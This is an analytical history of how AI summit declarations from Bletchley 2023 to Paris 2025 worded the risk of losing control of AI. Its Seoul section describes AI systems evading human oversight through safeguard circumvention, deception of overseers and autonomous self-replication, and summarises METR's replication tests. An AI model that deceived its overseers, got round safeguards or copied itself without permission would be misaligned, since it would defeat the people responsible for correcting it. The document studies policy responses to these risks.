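# Loss-of-control wording in AI summit declarations, from Seoul 2024 to New Delhi 2026

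## How summit declarations are written, and the control wording agreed at Bletchley Park

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, the first of which took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Company executives, academics and civil society groups attend alongside government delegations. Each summit has produced at least one short declaration or statement that governments endorse without taking on any legal duty. Britain convened the first meeting to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and put loss of control on the agenda as one of two main risks. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it.

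Later texts treat that risk very differently. The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 lists AI that evades human oversight as a possible severe risk. The Paris statement of February 2025 does not mention it, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". Working out which governments wanted the wording, and which removed it or never proposed it, requires knowing how these texts are written.

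| Summit | Date | Host | Endorsers of the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU (ministerial statement) |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
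| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The Seoul figure comes from the list of ministers at the start of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). A smaller group of leaders endorsed a separate declaration at the same summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the Paris and New Delhi figures, though it gives 58 countries for Paris in its table and 57 in its text. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

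### From the host's draft to the list of names

The host government drafts the declaration and other governments comment on it. For Bletchley, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, opened formal engagement in early September 2023. Two representatives of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with countries and leading AI companies, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). By mid-October a draft was circulating among the invited delegations. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a copy dated 16 October that Bloomberg had seen, and a second document that set 25 October as the target for final wording.

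The organisers seem to have met that target. The register entry for the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) dates a "final version of the communiqué" to 25 October, a week before the summit opened. Ministers therefore did not travel to Bletchley Park to negotiate the wording. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Bletchley was "more a conference than a summit". He thought the word "summit" may have been a mistake, because it suggests exhausted leaders arguing over text until four in the morning.

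Summit declarations involve no vote or parliamentary ratification. A government that dislikes the text can stay off the list of names at the end, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. Governments can also join late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

This freedom gives reluctant governments some leverage over a host that wants a long list of signatories. Every sentence has to be tolerable to the most sceptical government the host is unwilling to lose, and the easiest way to achieve that is usually to make the sentence vaguer. Clifford described the effect in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. Bletchley had two layers. The declaration belonged to the one meant to be truly global, which the British team expected from the first day to be "thin". The other, among Western countries, was "quite thick and getting thicker".

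The summit series partly fits that account, since the two texts with the most endorsers are also the two without the control wording. But the host also changed each time, and the contents of the first draft changed with the host. If nobody proposed the control wording, the number of endorsers cannot by itself explain why it is missing.

Much of a declaration's strength depends on its verbs. Governments that "recognise" something accept that it is true or that it matters, but promise nothing. In diplomatic usage, to "note" or "take note of" something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving or disapproving of it. Governments that "commit" promise to act in a certain way, although in a non-binding text the promise is only political. In the Seoul leaders' declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, governments "recognize" the particular responsibility of frontier developers,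 "note" the safety commitments those companies had made, and "strive" to promote cooperation on research. The choice of verbs can be pointed, as in a draft of the Paris statement that the news outlet Transformer printed in *Leaked*, where the participants "commend" the role of the two earlier summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments launched at them.

The strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration is "resolve", which occurs four times, always in relation to cooperation, research or dialogue. The declaration never uses "commit", but a week later British ministers told Parliament that it had "committed countries" to collaborate further (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

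### Why European Union papers matter as evidence

Hosts do not normally publish their drafts, so there is no public record of most of what governments ask for in these negotiations. The European Union is a partial exception because of a July 2016 ruling by its Court of Justice. In case C-660/13, the court confirmed that policy-making powers over non-binding texts agreed with countries outside the Union belong to the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The secretariats of the Council, the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service then agreed on a procedure for following the ruling, according to the Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017). The Commission negotiates a summit text on the Union's behalf, but it cannot endorse the text until the member states have cleared it.

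The Paris summit is a full example of the procedure. The dates here come from the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to take part, and the Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. The Commission then brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, where delegations could discuss them and send written comments. On 4 February it submitted a final version, revised in response to those comments, to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels for approval.

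The Seoul process was more hurried. The organisers told the Commission late that they wanted signatures, so the working party saw drafts on 8 May 2024 and the final versions followed on 13 May, eight days before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) also asked the ambassadors to let negotiators adjust the texts, provided the changes did "not affect the substance and intent of the EU positions". For New Delhi, the Commission's notice that it intended to discuss a declaration is dated 15 January 2026, a month before the summit, in the register entry for the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026).

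Each stage leaves a dated document. Where two versions of a text survive, a reader can date the addition or removal of a phrase to within days, which is far more reliable than participants' memories. The papers are less useful for establishing who was responsible. They attribute comments to "the delegations" without naming countries, and they record only what happened in Brussels, so a request that Beijing or Washington made directly to the host would not appear. Many are also marked LIMITE, which restricts their circulation. The "final version" of the Bletchley text is one of these, and the public register gives its title and date but not its wording. Leaks published by journalists have to fill such gaps.

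### Naming the hazard, asking for oversight, or silence

Governments can address control in a summit text in three ways. They can name the hazard, which is that AI could escape, resist or deceive its overseers, or otherwise slip out of their control. They can call for human oversight as a principle, so that people can monitor, correct and stop an AI system. Or they can leave the subject out. Every summit text can be placed on a scale with naming the hazard at the top, calling for oversight in the middle and omitting the subject at the bottom.

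A call for human oversight of AI is not evidence that the governments making it took loss of control seriously. The two are easy to confuse because both concern human control. A bank that has a clerk check each loan application its software rejects is practising human oversight, but nobody there supposes that the software will try to get round the clerk. A government can likewise support oversight wholeheartedly while regarding loss of control as far-fetched.

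Counting how often a declaration uses the word "safety" does not show whether it addresses loss of control either. Singh and colleagues found 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. But the term is broad. Before the first summit, the UK government acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and used the term for preventing many kinds of harm, including psychological and economic harm. A declaration could therefore mention safety often and refer only to problems such as biased hiring software.

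### The Bletchley wording

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official text, contains both sorts of language in neighbouring paragraphs. One paragraph lists "appropriate human oversight" among matters that need attention, along with fairness, privacy and bias mitigation. It is a standard statement of principle about AI in ordinary domains such as housing, employment and education.

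In the next paragraph, on frontier AI, the governments say that "substantial risks" may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Control appears once more later in the declaration, where they encourage developers to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control".

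The mention of alignment at the end of the main phrase narrows the meaning of "issues of control", which on its own could also refer to an operator losing a data link or a dispute over who owns a model. Alignment is the field's term for getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment means the system pursues something else. The phrase therefore refers to problems with what the system is pursuing. "Unintended" separates these problems from misuse, since no malicious person need be involved. The same paragraph allows for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and the natural reading is that "deliberate" refers to misuse and "unintentional" to failures of control. On that reading, the governments accepted that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe without anyone wishing it.

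It seems fairer to put the declaration on the top step of the scale, though only just, because it treats a failure of control as a source of danger and does not merely commend oversight as good practice. A strict reader might place it a step lower because the phrase is soft. It does not describe an AI system escaping, resisting or deceiving, and "issues" could mean a nuisance or a disaster. The words "loss of control" do not occur anywhere in the declaration, and the domains that the governments single out for special concern, cybersecurity and biotechnology, are also the usual examples of misuse.

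The declaration ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union. The heading describes them as "represented" at the summit, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the countries attending had agreed to the declaration on 1 November. The list includes the United States, China, India, France, South Korea and Switzerland, but not Russia. Every government that has hosted a summit in the series, and the one that hosts next, therefore accepted the control phrase in 2023.

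The list names only six of the EU's 27 member states separately, but the EU's own entry represents more governments than those six. All the delegations in the Council voted in favour of endorsement in a written procedure that closed on 30 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023). A government's presence on the list shows that it found the whole text acceptable, but not that it wanted this phrase.

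### How the phrase got in, and how it changed

Britain's desire to include loss of control is well documented. The UK government announced before the summit that it would focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and it linked loss of control to advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies, saying they were already working on those issues.

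The draft of 16 October set out this agenda in stronger language than the governments eventually agreed. Milligan and Deutsch quoted enough of it that several passages can be compared with the final version.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Agreed declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| Control | Systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
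| Source of possible catastrophe | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) quoted the same sentence on control, but it relied on the draft that Bloomberg had seen, so the two reports count as one source. That source looks reliable, because much of the quoted draft closely matches the declaration that followed.

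The wording was softened throughout the document. "Dangerous" occurs four times in the quoted passages of the draft and nowhere in the final text, although "catastrophic" remains. The control sentence changed more than those around it. Elsewhere one adjective replaced another, but here a whole description of what an AI system might do was removed. A reference to alignment replaced it, restoring the word "intent" from the earlier British formula but not "values". A phrase about "our values" would have been awkward in a text meant for China, Saudi Arabia and the United States alike. That may be why it was left out, but no public document confirms it.

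The wording very probably changed in the nine days between 16 October and the "final version" of 25 October. No public record identifies who asked for the change. Britain is unlikely to have done so on its own initiative, since it kept using the stronger term, "loss of control", wherever it did not need anyone's agreement. One Bletchley session was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Ministers later told the UK Parliament that those attending had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", though they acknowledged that participants held "a range of views" about which risks should come first.

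The European Commission does not look like the source either. Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the summit's approach to match the EU's own AI legislation, including a focus on advanced systems' potential to "lose control". This suggests that the Commission wanted the subject covered, though it may have had its own view of the sentence's wording. The evidence pointing to the United States is slight. After Vice-President Kamala Harris's keynote speech, Martin was sure that Washington was focused on practical mitigation, although Harris had not dismissed existential risk altogether. A government with that focus might well prefer the milder phrase, but nobody has reported that the United States asked for it.

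The little evidence available suggests that China did not object to the control wording, although it is the obvious suspect because its presence had been the most contentious in Britain. Clifford, who travelled to Beijing before the summit, told ChinaTalk that the talks there were more like "pushing on an open door" than the British team had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the hosts' presentation on risk covered what Clifford called "autonomous replication and augmentation", meaning AI systems copying and improving themselves. The presentation does not establish the Chinese government's negotiating position, and Clifford had an interest in making the summit look successful. His account still makes it hard to assume that Chinese officials found the idea foreign or objectionable.

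The value of such mild wording was disputed almost immediately. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been the easy case, because it is not hard to get governments to call a new technology important. Clifford thought that was fair, but defended the declaration on narrower grounds. He said China had felt well behind in AI in late 2023 and was ready to talk, and that wording agreed then could help keep talks going when governments were less willing to cooperate. China had since regained confidence, and Clifford was not sure that a summit held in May would have produced even this mild wording.

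## The Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and its ministerial statement has the clearest control wording in any of the main summit texts. Governments at Bletchley had agreed on the phrase "unintended issues of control", while the ministers in Seoul described AI systems that deceive people, get round safeguards and copy themselves without permission. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the statement.

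### The leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May. Technology ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. Each meeting produced its own text, and the lists of governments that endorsed them differ a great deal.

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same group had met at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023 to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). India and China were not part of the group.

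The leaders' declaration mentions a "broad range of risks" and calls for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy, but it does not mention loss of control or use the words "control" or "oversight". Its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns cooperation among AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models. The annex does not mention loss of control either, so both texts belong on the bottom step of the scale.

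The loss-of-control wording is in the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the two groups of signatories side by side. Other accounts are less careful. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the ten-country statement on safety institutes as a main result and omits the ministers' statement. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the leaders' declaration.

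India took part in the Seoul summit, although readers of such accounts could easily conclude otherwise. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists India among both the participants in the ministers' sessions and the governments that adopted the statement. France and the United States endorsed both texts.

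The two lists also fit poorly with Clifford's picture of a thin global layer and a thick Western one. The ministerial statement named the loss-of-control hazard while the ten-country leaders' text omitted it, the reverse of what we would expect if wider agreement always weakened the wording. The reason may simply be that leaders often leave technical detail to ministers. Still, the ministerial list included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so a group that broad could evidently accept strong control wording in May 2024.

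### "Capability or propensity"

In paragraph 1.4 of the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A capability is something a model can do, even if it never does, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that tells a convincing lie when a tester asks for one has shown a capability to deceive. If the model hides its mistakes from the tester without anyone asking it to, that is evidence of a propensity.

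AI researchers had drawn this distinction to decide what to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, proposed tests for dangerous capabilities and separate "alignment evaluations". A later review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), explains that alignment evaluations examine whether a system tends to use its capabilities for harm, for instance because it is pursuing goals its users did not intend. The review also says that the ability to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto a new server would help a misaligned system "better evade human oversight", which is nearly the same phrase the ministers used.

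The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" gave testers very little to look for. The Seoul phrase covers two specific things, a model's ability to evade human oversight and its inclination to do so. Because they are joined by "or", a model with the ability would qualify even if nobody had seen it try. A government could therefore endorse the sentence without believing that any existing model was inclined to escape, which probably made it easier to sign.

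### The means of evasion

Ministers then listed ways a model might evade oversight, beginning with "safeguard circumvention". Here the phrase refers to the model itself getting round a safeguard, though in everyday use it often refers to people doing so, such as a user who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions. Ministers dealt with human attackers in paragraph 1.2, which lists robustness against "malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation" among the criteria for assessing a model.

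"Manipulation and deception" come next, and again the meaning has changed since Bletchley. The earlier declaration mentioned AI's capability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", which describes deepfakes and similar material. In Seoul, ministers worried that a model might deceive the people responsible for it. There was a little evidence for this by then. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, cited case studies in which AI systems learned, without being prompted, to induce false beliefs in others because doing so helped them reach a goal.

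The last item, "autonomous replication and adaptation", is a technical term with a traceable origin. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced it for a cluster of abilities that they wanted to measure. Most of them worked at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. By their definition a system has reached this level to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

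- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online;
- spend what it has earned or acquired on further computing power;
- set up working copies of itself on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and try a different one.

The researchers built four agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Claude to software that let them run commands and, in most cases, browse the web. They gave each agent twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's university login with a phishing email. (The student had agreed to take part, and a human overseer intercepted the emails.) The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the phishing task, one of them researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. The researchers concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of replicating and adapting on their own,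 but that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

A model can meet Kinniment and colleagues' definition without being able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control, because they wanted a measure that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. They worried that it would be hard to put any limit on what a system might do once thousands or millions of copies were running outside human control. The ministers used the term more narrowly, as one way of evading oversight.

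That narrower use may explain why the statement counts replication and adaptation as a hazard only when "conducted without explicit human approval or permission". A researcher who tells a model to copy itself inside a sealed test environment has given permission, so the condition excludes that experiment. Grammatically, the condition applies to replication and adaptation, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* extended it to systems that "act otherwise autonomously" without approval, which would include a great deal of ordinary automation.

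The approval condition also has a weakness, because ministers did not specify whose approval counts. If a criminal explicitly orders a stolen model to spread across the internet, a human has approved the copying, so the clause, read literally, does not apply. METR's definition would still cover that case, but the statement covers it only through its general reference to misuse.

### More data, and the need to prevent misalignment

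In the second sentence of paragraph 1.4, ministers "note the importance of gathering further empirical data" about models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can plan and act towards goals with little supervision. They also "acknowledge the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models. They joined the two points with "at the same time as" so that a shortage of evidence would not count as a reason to wait.

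The request for data was fair because the science was unsettled. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* found broad agreement among experts that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. The experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. There was no agreed method for estimating its likelihood.

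The theoretical evidence was hard to apply to real systems. In some mathematical models, idealised agents that plan well enough tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. But most of these results assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what they train a system to do. The obvious way to make progress was to collect data from actual AI systems, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded "modest advancement" in control-undermining capabilities over the following months.

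The Seoul statement was the first summit declaration to use the word "misalignment". The Bletchley declaration had mentioned alignment only to say that issues of control related to it. The Seoul statement placed misalignment beside misuse, but the governments only "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misalignment, which is weaker than promising to do so. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's press release at the close of the summit, went further than the statement and said that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards.

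The only safeguard the ministers named is "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". This is somewhat circular, because the danger here is that the system evades oversight. Oversight is a good remedy for many other faults, but it offers little protection when the model can deceive the overseer. The phrase also appears in paragraph 1.1 as a general principle, next to privacy and transparency. The statement thus contains both the middle and the top steps of the scale, and paragraph 1.4 puts it at the top without the generous reading that the Bletchley phrase needed.

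A report by the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, opened with a pledge to cooperate against the dangers of AI, "including its ability to dodge human control".

### The comparison with chemical and biological weapons

Paragraph 1.3 covers a more familiar danger, that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. Ministers also called this a severe risk, in almost the same words.

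| | Paragraph 1.3 | Paragraph 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model helps non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons | A model evades human oversight |
| Property of the model | Capability | Capability or propensity |
| Malicious person needed | Yes | No |
| International law cited | Chemical Weapons Convention, Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, human rights law | None |
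| Call for more data | None | Yes, on models with highly advanced agentic capabilities |
| Response | Act consistently with existing law and continue multilateral discussion | Prevent misuse and misalignment, partly by working with developers on safeguards |

Paragraph 1.3 does not need the word "propensity" because the motive comes from the person who wants the weapon, and the model only has to help.

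A larger difference is that only paragraph 1.3 could draw on existing treaties. Governments had spent decades outlawing chemical and biological weapons, and Resolution 1540 already obliged them to keep such weapons away from non-state actors, so endorsing paragraph 1.3 meant applying existing duties to AI. Paragraph 1.4 cites no treaty because there was none on AI systems that evade human oversight. There were also no agreed definitions, inspectors or reporting duties to build on. The summit text was itself the international recognition of the problem, so if a later summit left the wording out, little would remain in international law.

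The call for data is also oddly one-sided, because ministers asked for more evidence only about AI evading oversight. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* found no strong evidence that the models available at the time could help anyone make biological weapons either, and both dangers lay mostly in the future. Some governments may have found the danger of AI evading oversight harder to believe in, or the drafters may have followed the scientists, who disagreed about it more sharply.

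### Risk thresholds before the French summit

Ministers also acknowledged a role in identifying risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations" (paragraph 1.2). In paragraph W3, in the closing part of the statement, they agreed that governments would work with companies, academics and civil society to identify these thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France, then less than nine months away.

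A threshold makes a general worry testable. Governments first decide which outcomes count as severe. Specialists then work out which capabilities a model would need to cause those outcomes, and design tests for them. The phrase about mitigations means that the danger is judged as if there were no safeguards. A model beyond the threshold may still be acceptable, but only if its developer has safeguards that work.

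Paragraph 1.4 counts evasion of oversight as a severe risk, so the thresholds should have covered it. The British press release described the promise this way, citing help with chemical or biological weapons and the "ability to evade human oversight" as examples. The wording mattered in practice because, if governments had kept to the plan, they would have had to decide how much ability to deceive or self-replicate was too much.

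Autonomous replication and adaptation would have been difficult to measure. METR's twelve tasks were a starting point, since its researchers expected any system with this capability to complete most or all of them. Failing the tasks was therefore some evidence that an agent lacked the capability, but passing them would have been much weaker evidence that it had it, because the tasks were deliberately easier than surviving unaided in the real world. People at the summit also disagreed about what they were trying to measure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters that he had asked everyone he met in Seoul what safety meant to them and "had a different answer from each person".

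The promise was also heavily qualified. Governments "plan to collaborate", with an "ambition" to develop "proposals" that are only "for consideration". The statement does not commit them to act when a model crosses a threshold. Computer Weekly's headline, that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk", overstated this promise. The later Paris statement contains no thresholds.

The day before the ministerial statement, sixteen companies agreed to something more definite, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on the summit's first day. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company was to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider risks "intolerable"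 unless mitigated. If mitigations could not keep a model below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* states that details of the thresholds were due before the French summit, the same deadline that governments had set themselves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later.

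Donelan, the British technology secretary, presented the two efforts as a pair. Companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would agree on where risks become severe. On paper, a company had to stop if it crossed its own threshold, while governments only had to discuss where thresholds might be set. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR and one of the researchers behind the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", told Computer Weekly that international agreement on red lines was "vital".

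### Who wanted the wording

No public document identifies the government that proposed paragraph 1.4, and the drafting papers that might do so are restricted. According to a note from the Council of the European Union, the versions that the Commission submitted on 13 May 2024 reflected comments from member states' officials, but the note does not describe those comments.

The Austrian Parliament's *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) lists the draft of 13 May under a different title, "Ministerial Joint Statement by countries attending the Ministers' session", and marks it LIMITE. The title therefore changed in the last nine days before adoption. It is unknown whether paragraph 1.4 also changed. No draft has leaked, as one did from Bletchley, so the paragraph's history has to be inferred from what governments were saying and doing elsewhere.

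Britain is the most likely source of the wording. It had put loss of control on the agenda at Bletchley and kept using the term when its partners preferred a milder one. It co-chaired the Seoul summit, and its AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat of the interim scientific report, so British officials worked closely with scientists who used this vocabulary. The report lists the capabilities needed to "autonomously replicate and adapt", along with persuasion and exploiting software vulnerabilities, among those that could make loss of control more likely.

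The scientific report is a less likely source of the sentence. It came out shortly before the summit, when drafting was far advanced, and the main technical term had been public since the METR paper of 2023. The ministers only "note" the report's publication, though it may well have given them confidence that the subject was respectable. The report's advisory panel included nominees of 30 countries, among them India, France, the United States and China.

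The American connection is stronger than it was at Bletchley. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which the president signed two days before the first summit, defined a class of powerful AI models by the dangerous tasks they might perform well. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
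- enabling powerful cyber attacks;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

Without cyber attacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, the American list is close to the pair of severe risks in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of the Seoul statement. The American phrase could also cover a person using a model to escape oversight, whereas in the Seoul statement it is plainly the model that evades it. The resemblance still suggests that American officials would have been comfortable with the Seoul wording, and they may have supplied part of it.

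Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the METR paper, advised on the interim scientific report before joining the US AI Safety Institute. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, published a strategy for that institute on the summit's first day, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. These connections don't show that an American drafted the statement, but they do mean that the concept was familiar inside the US government, at least until President Trump took office and rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, a date confirmed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

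South Korea had other priorities. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) said that he wanted to expand the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. The dangers he mentioned were the digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* reported that Yoon's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told the ministers' session that it should look for practical ways to make AI safe and its development sustainable.

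South Korea's contribution is easier to see in the paragraph on low-power AI chips, which its semiconductor industry hoped to sell. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* treats that passage as part of South Korea's own vision for AI. Lee also took the issue of control seriously, and his foreword to the interim scientific report listed "autonomous systems exceeding human control" among the concerns that called for a global conversation. As host, South Korea seems to have accepted the loss-of-control wording readily without having campaigned for it.

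The safety institutes' part in the drafting is less clear. Ministers gave them a role in sharing test data and drawing up testing guidelines, and their staff would have understood "propensity" better than most diplomats, but no published account describes them as drafters. The best guess is that Britain proposed the wording with American support, using the language of people who test models. All the evidence for this is circumstantial, and a single leaked draft could prove it wrong.

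### China's absence from the list

Brazil, China and Ireland are on the Bletchley list but not the Seoul one. The Seoul list adds Mexico and New Zealand, for a total of 27 countries, down from 28.

China attended the meeting but does not appear on the official lists of governments that adopted the statement. The British press release says China participated in person, with representatives from government, academia, civil society and leading companies, and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists China among the participants but not among the adopting governments. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), published the same day, reports that China was present and "is not part of the agreements". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives had signed a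 ministerial statement, but the official lists are better evidence.

The official accounts don't explain China's absence. There is only a weak case that it was due to paragraph 1.4, where the control wording was much stronger than it had been six months earlier. Ireland was also absent, which doesn't suggest an objection because the EU endorsed the statement on behalf of its members. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel of the interim scientific report, which has a section on loss of control, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had accepted the company commitments a day earlier.

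Other parts of the statement could have kept China from signing. Ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries, which a government might dislike for reasons of secrecy or commercial advantage. Beijing may also have been unwilling to endorse a text that built on a leaders' discussion from which it had been excluded. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, much as Britain had left it out of the leaders' session at Bletchley. These explanations are conjectures, as is Clifford's suspicion that China had become less interested in signing summit texts.

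## The Paris statement of February 2025

China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, but it endorsed the one from the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, dated 11 February 2025, omits the earlier loss-of-control wording. Nothing in it concerns AI systems that escape, resist or deceive people, and it does not contain the words "control" or "oversight".

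Of the 27 countries that had endorsed the Seoul wording nine months earlier, 21 endorsed the Paris text, which omitted that wording. The other six were Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States.

The number of signatories took some time to settle. The French presidency's English release, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), listed 73 names, including the software company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and Estonia twice. It had only 57 different countries because it omitted Cambodia. A later list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. This difference probably explains why some sources give 57 countries and others 58.

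### Six priorities and one named risk

The governments affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- deploying AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- coordinating international governance.

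Nine founding members, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, open tools and training. The governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised the need for a network of observatories on jobs.

Paragraph 5 comes closest to the subject of the earlier summits. It begins by making the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". The governments then "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. Social media companies also use "trust and safety" as the name for their departments that deal with abuse and false content, and that meaning fits the rest of the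 paragraph fairly well.

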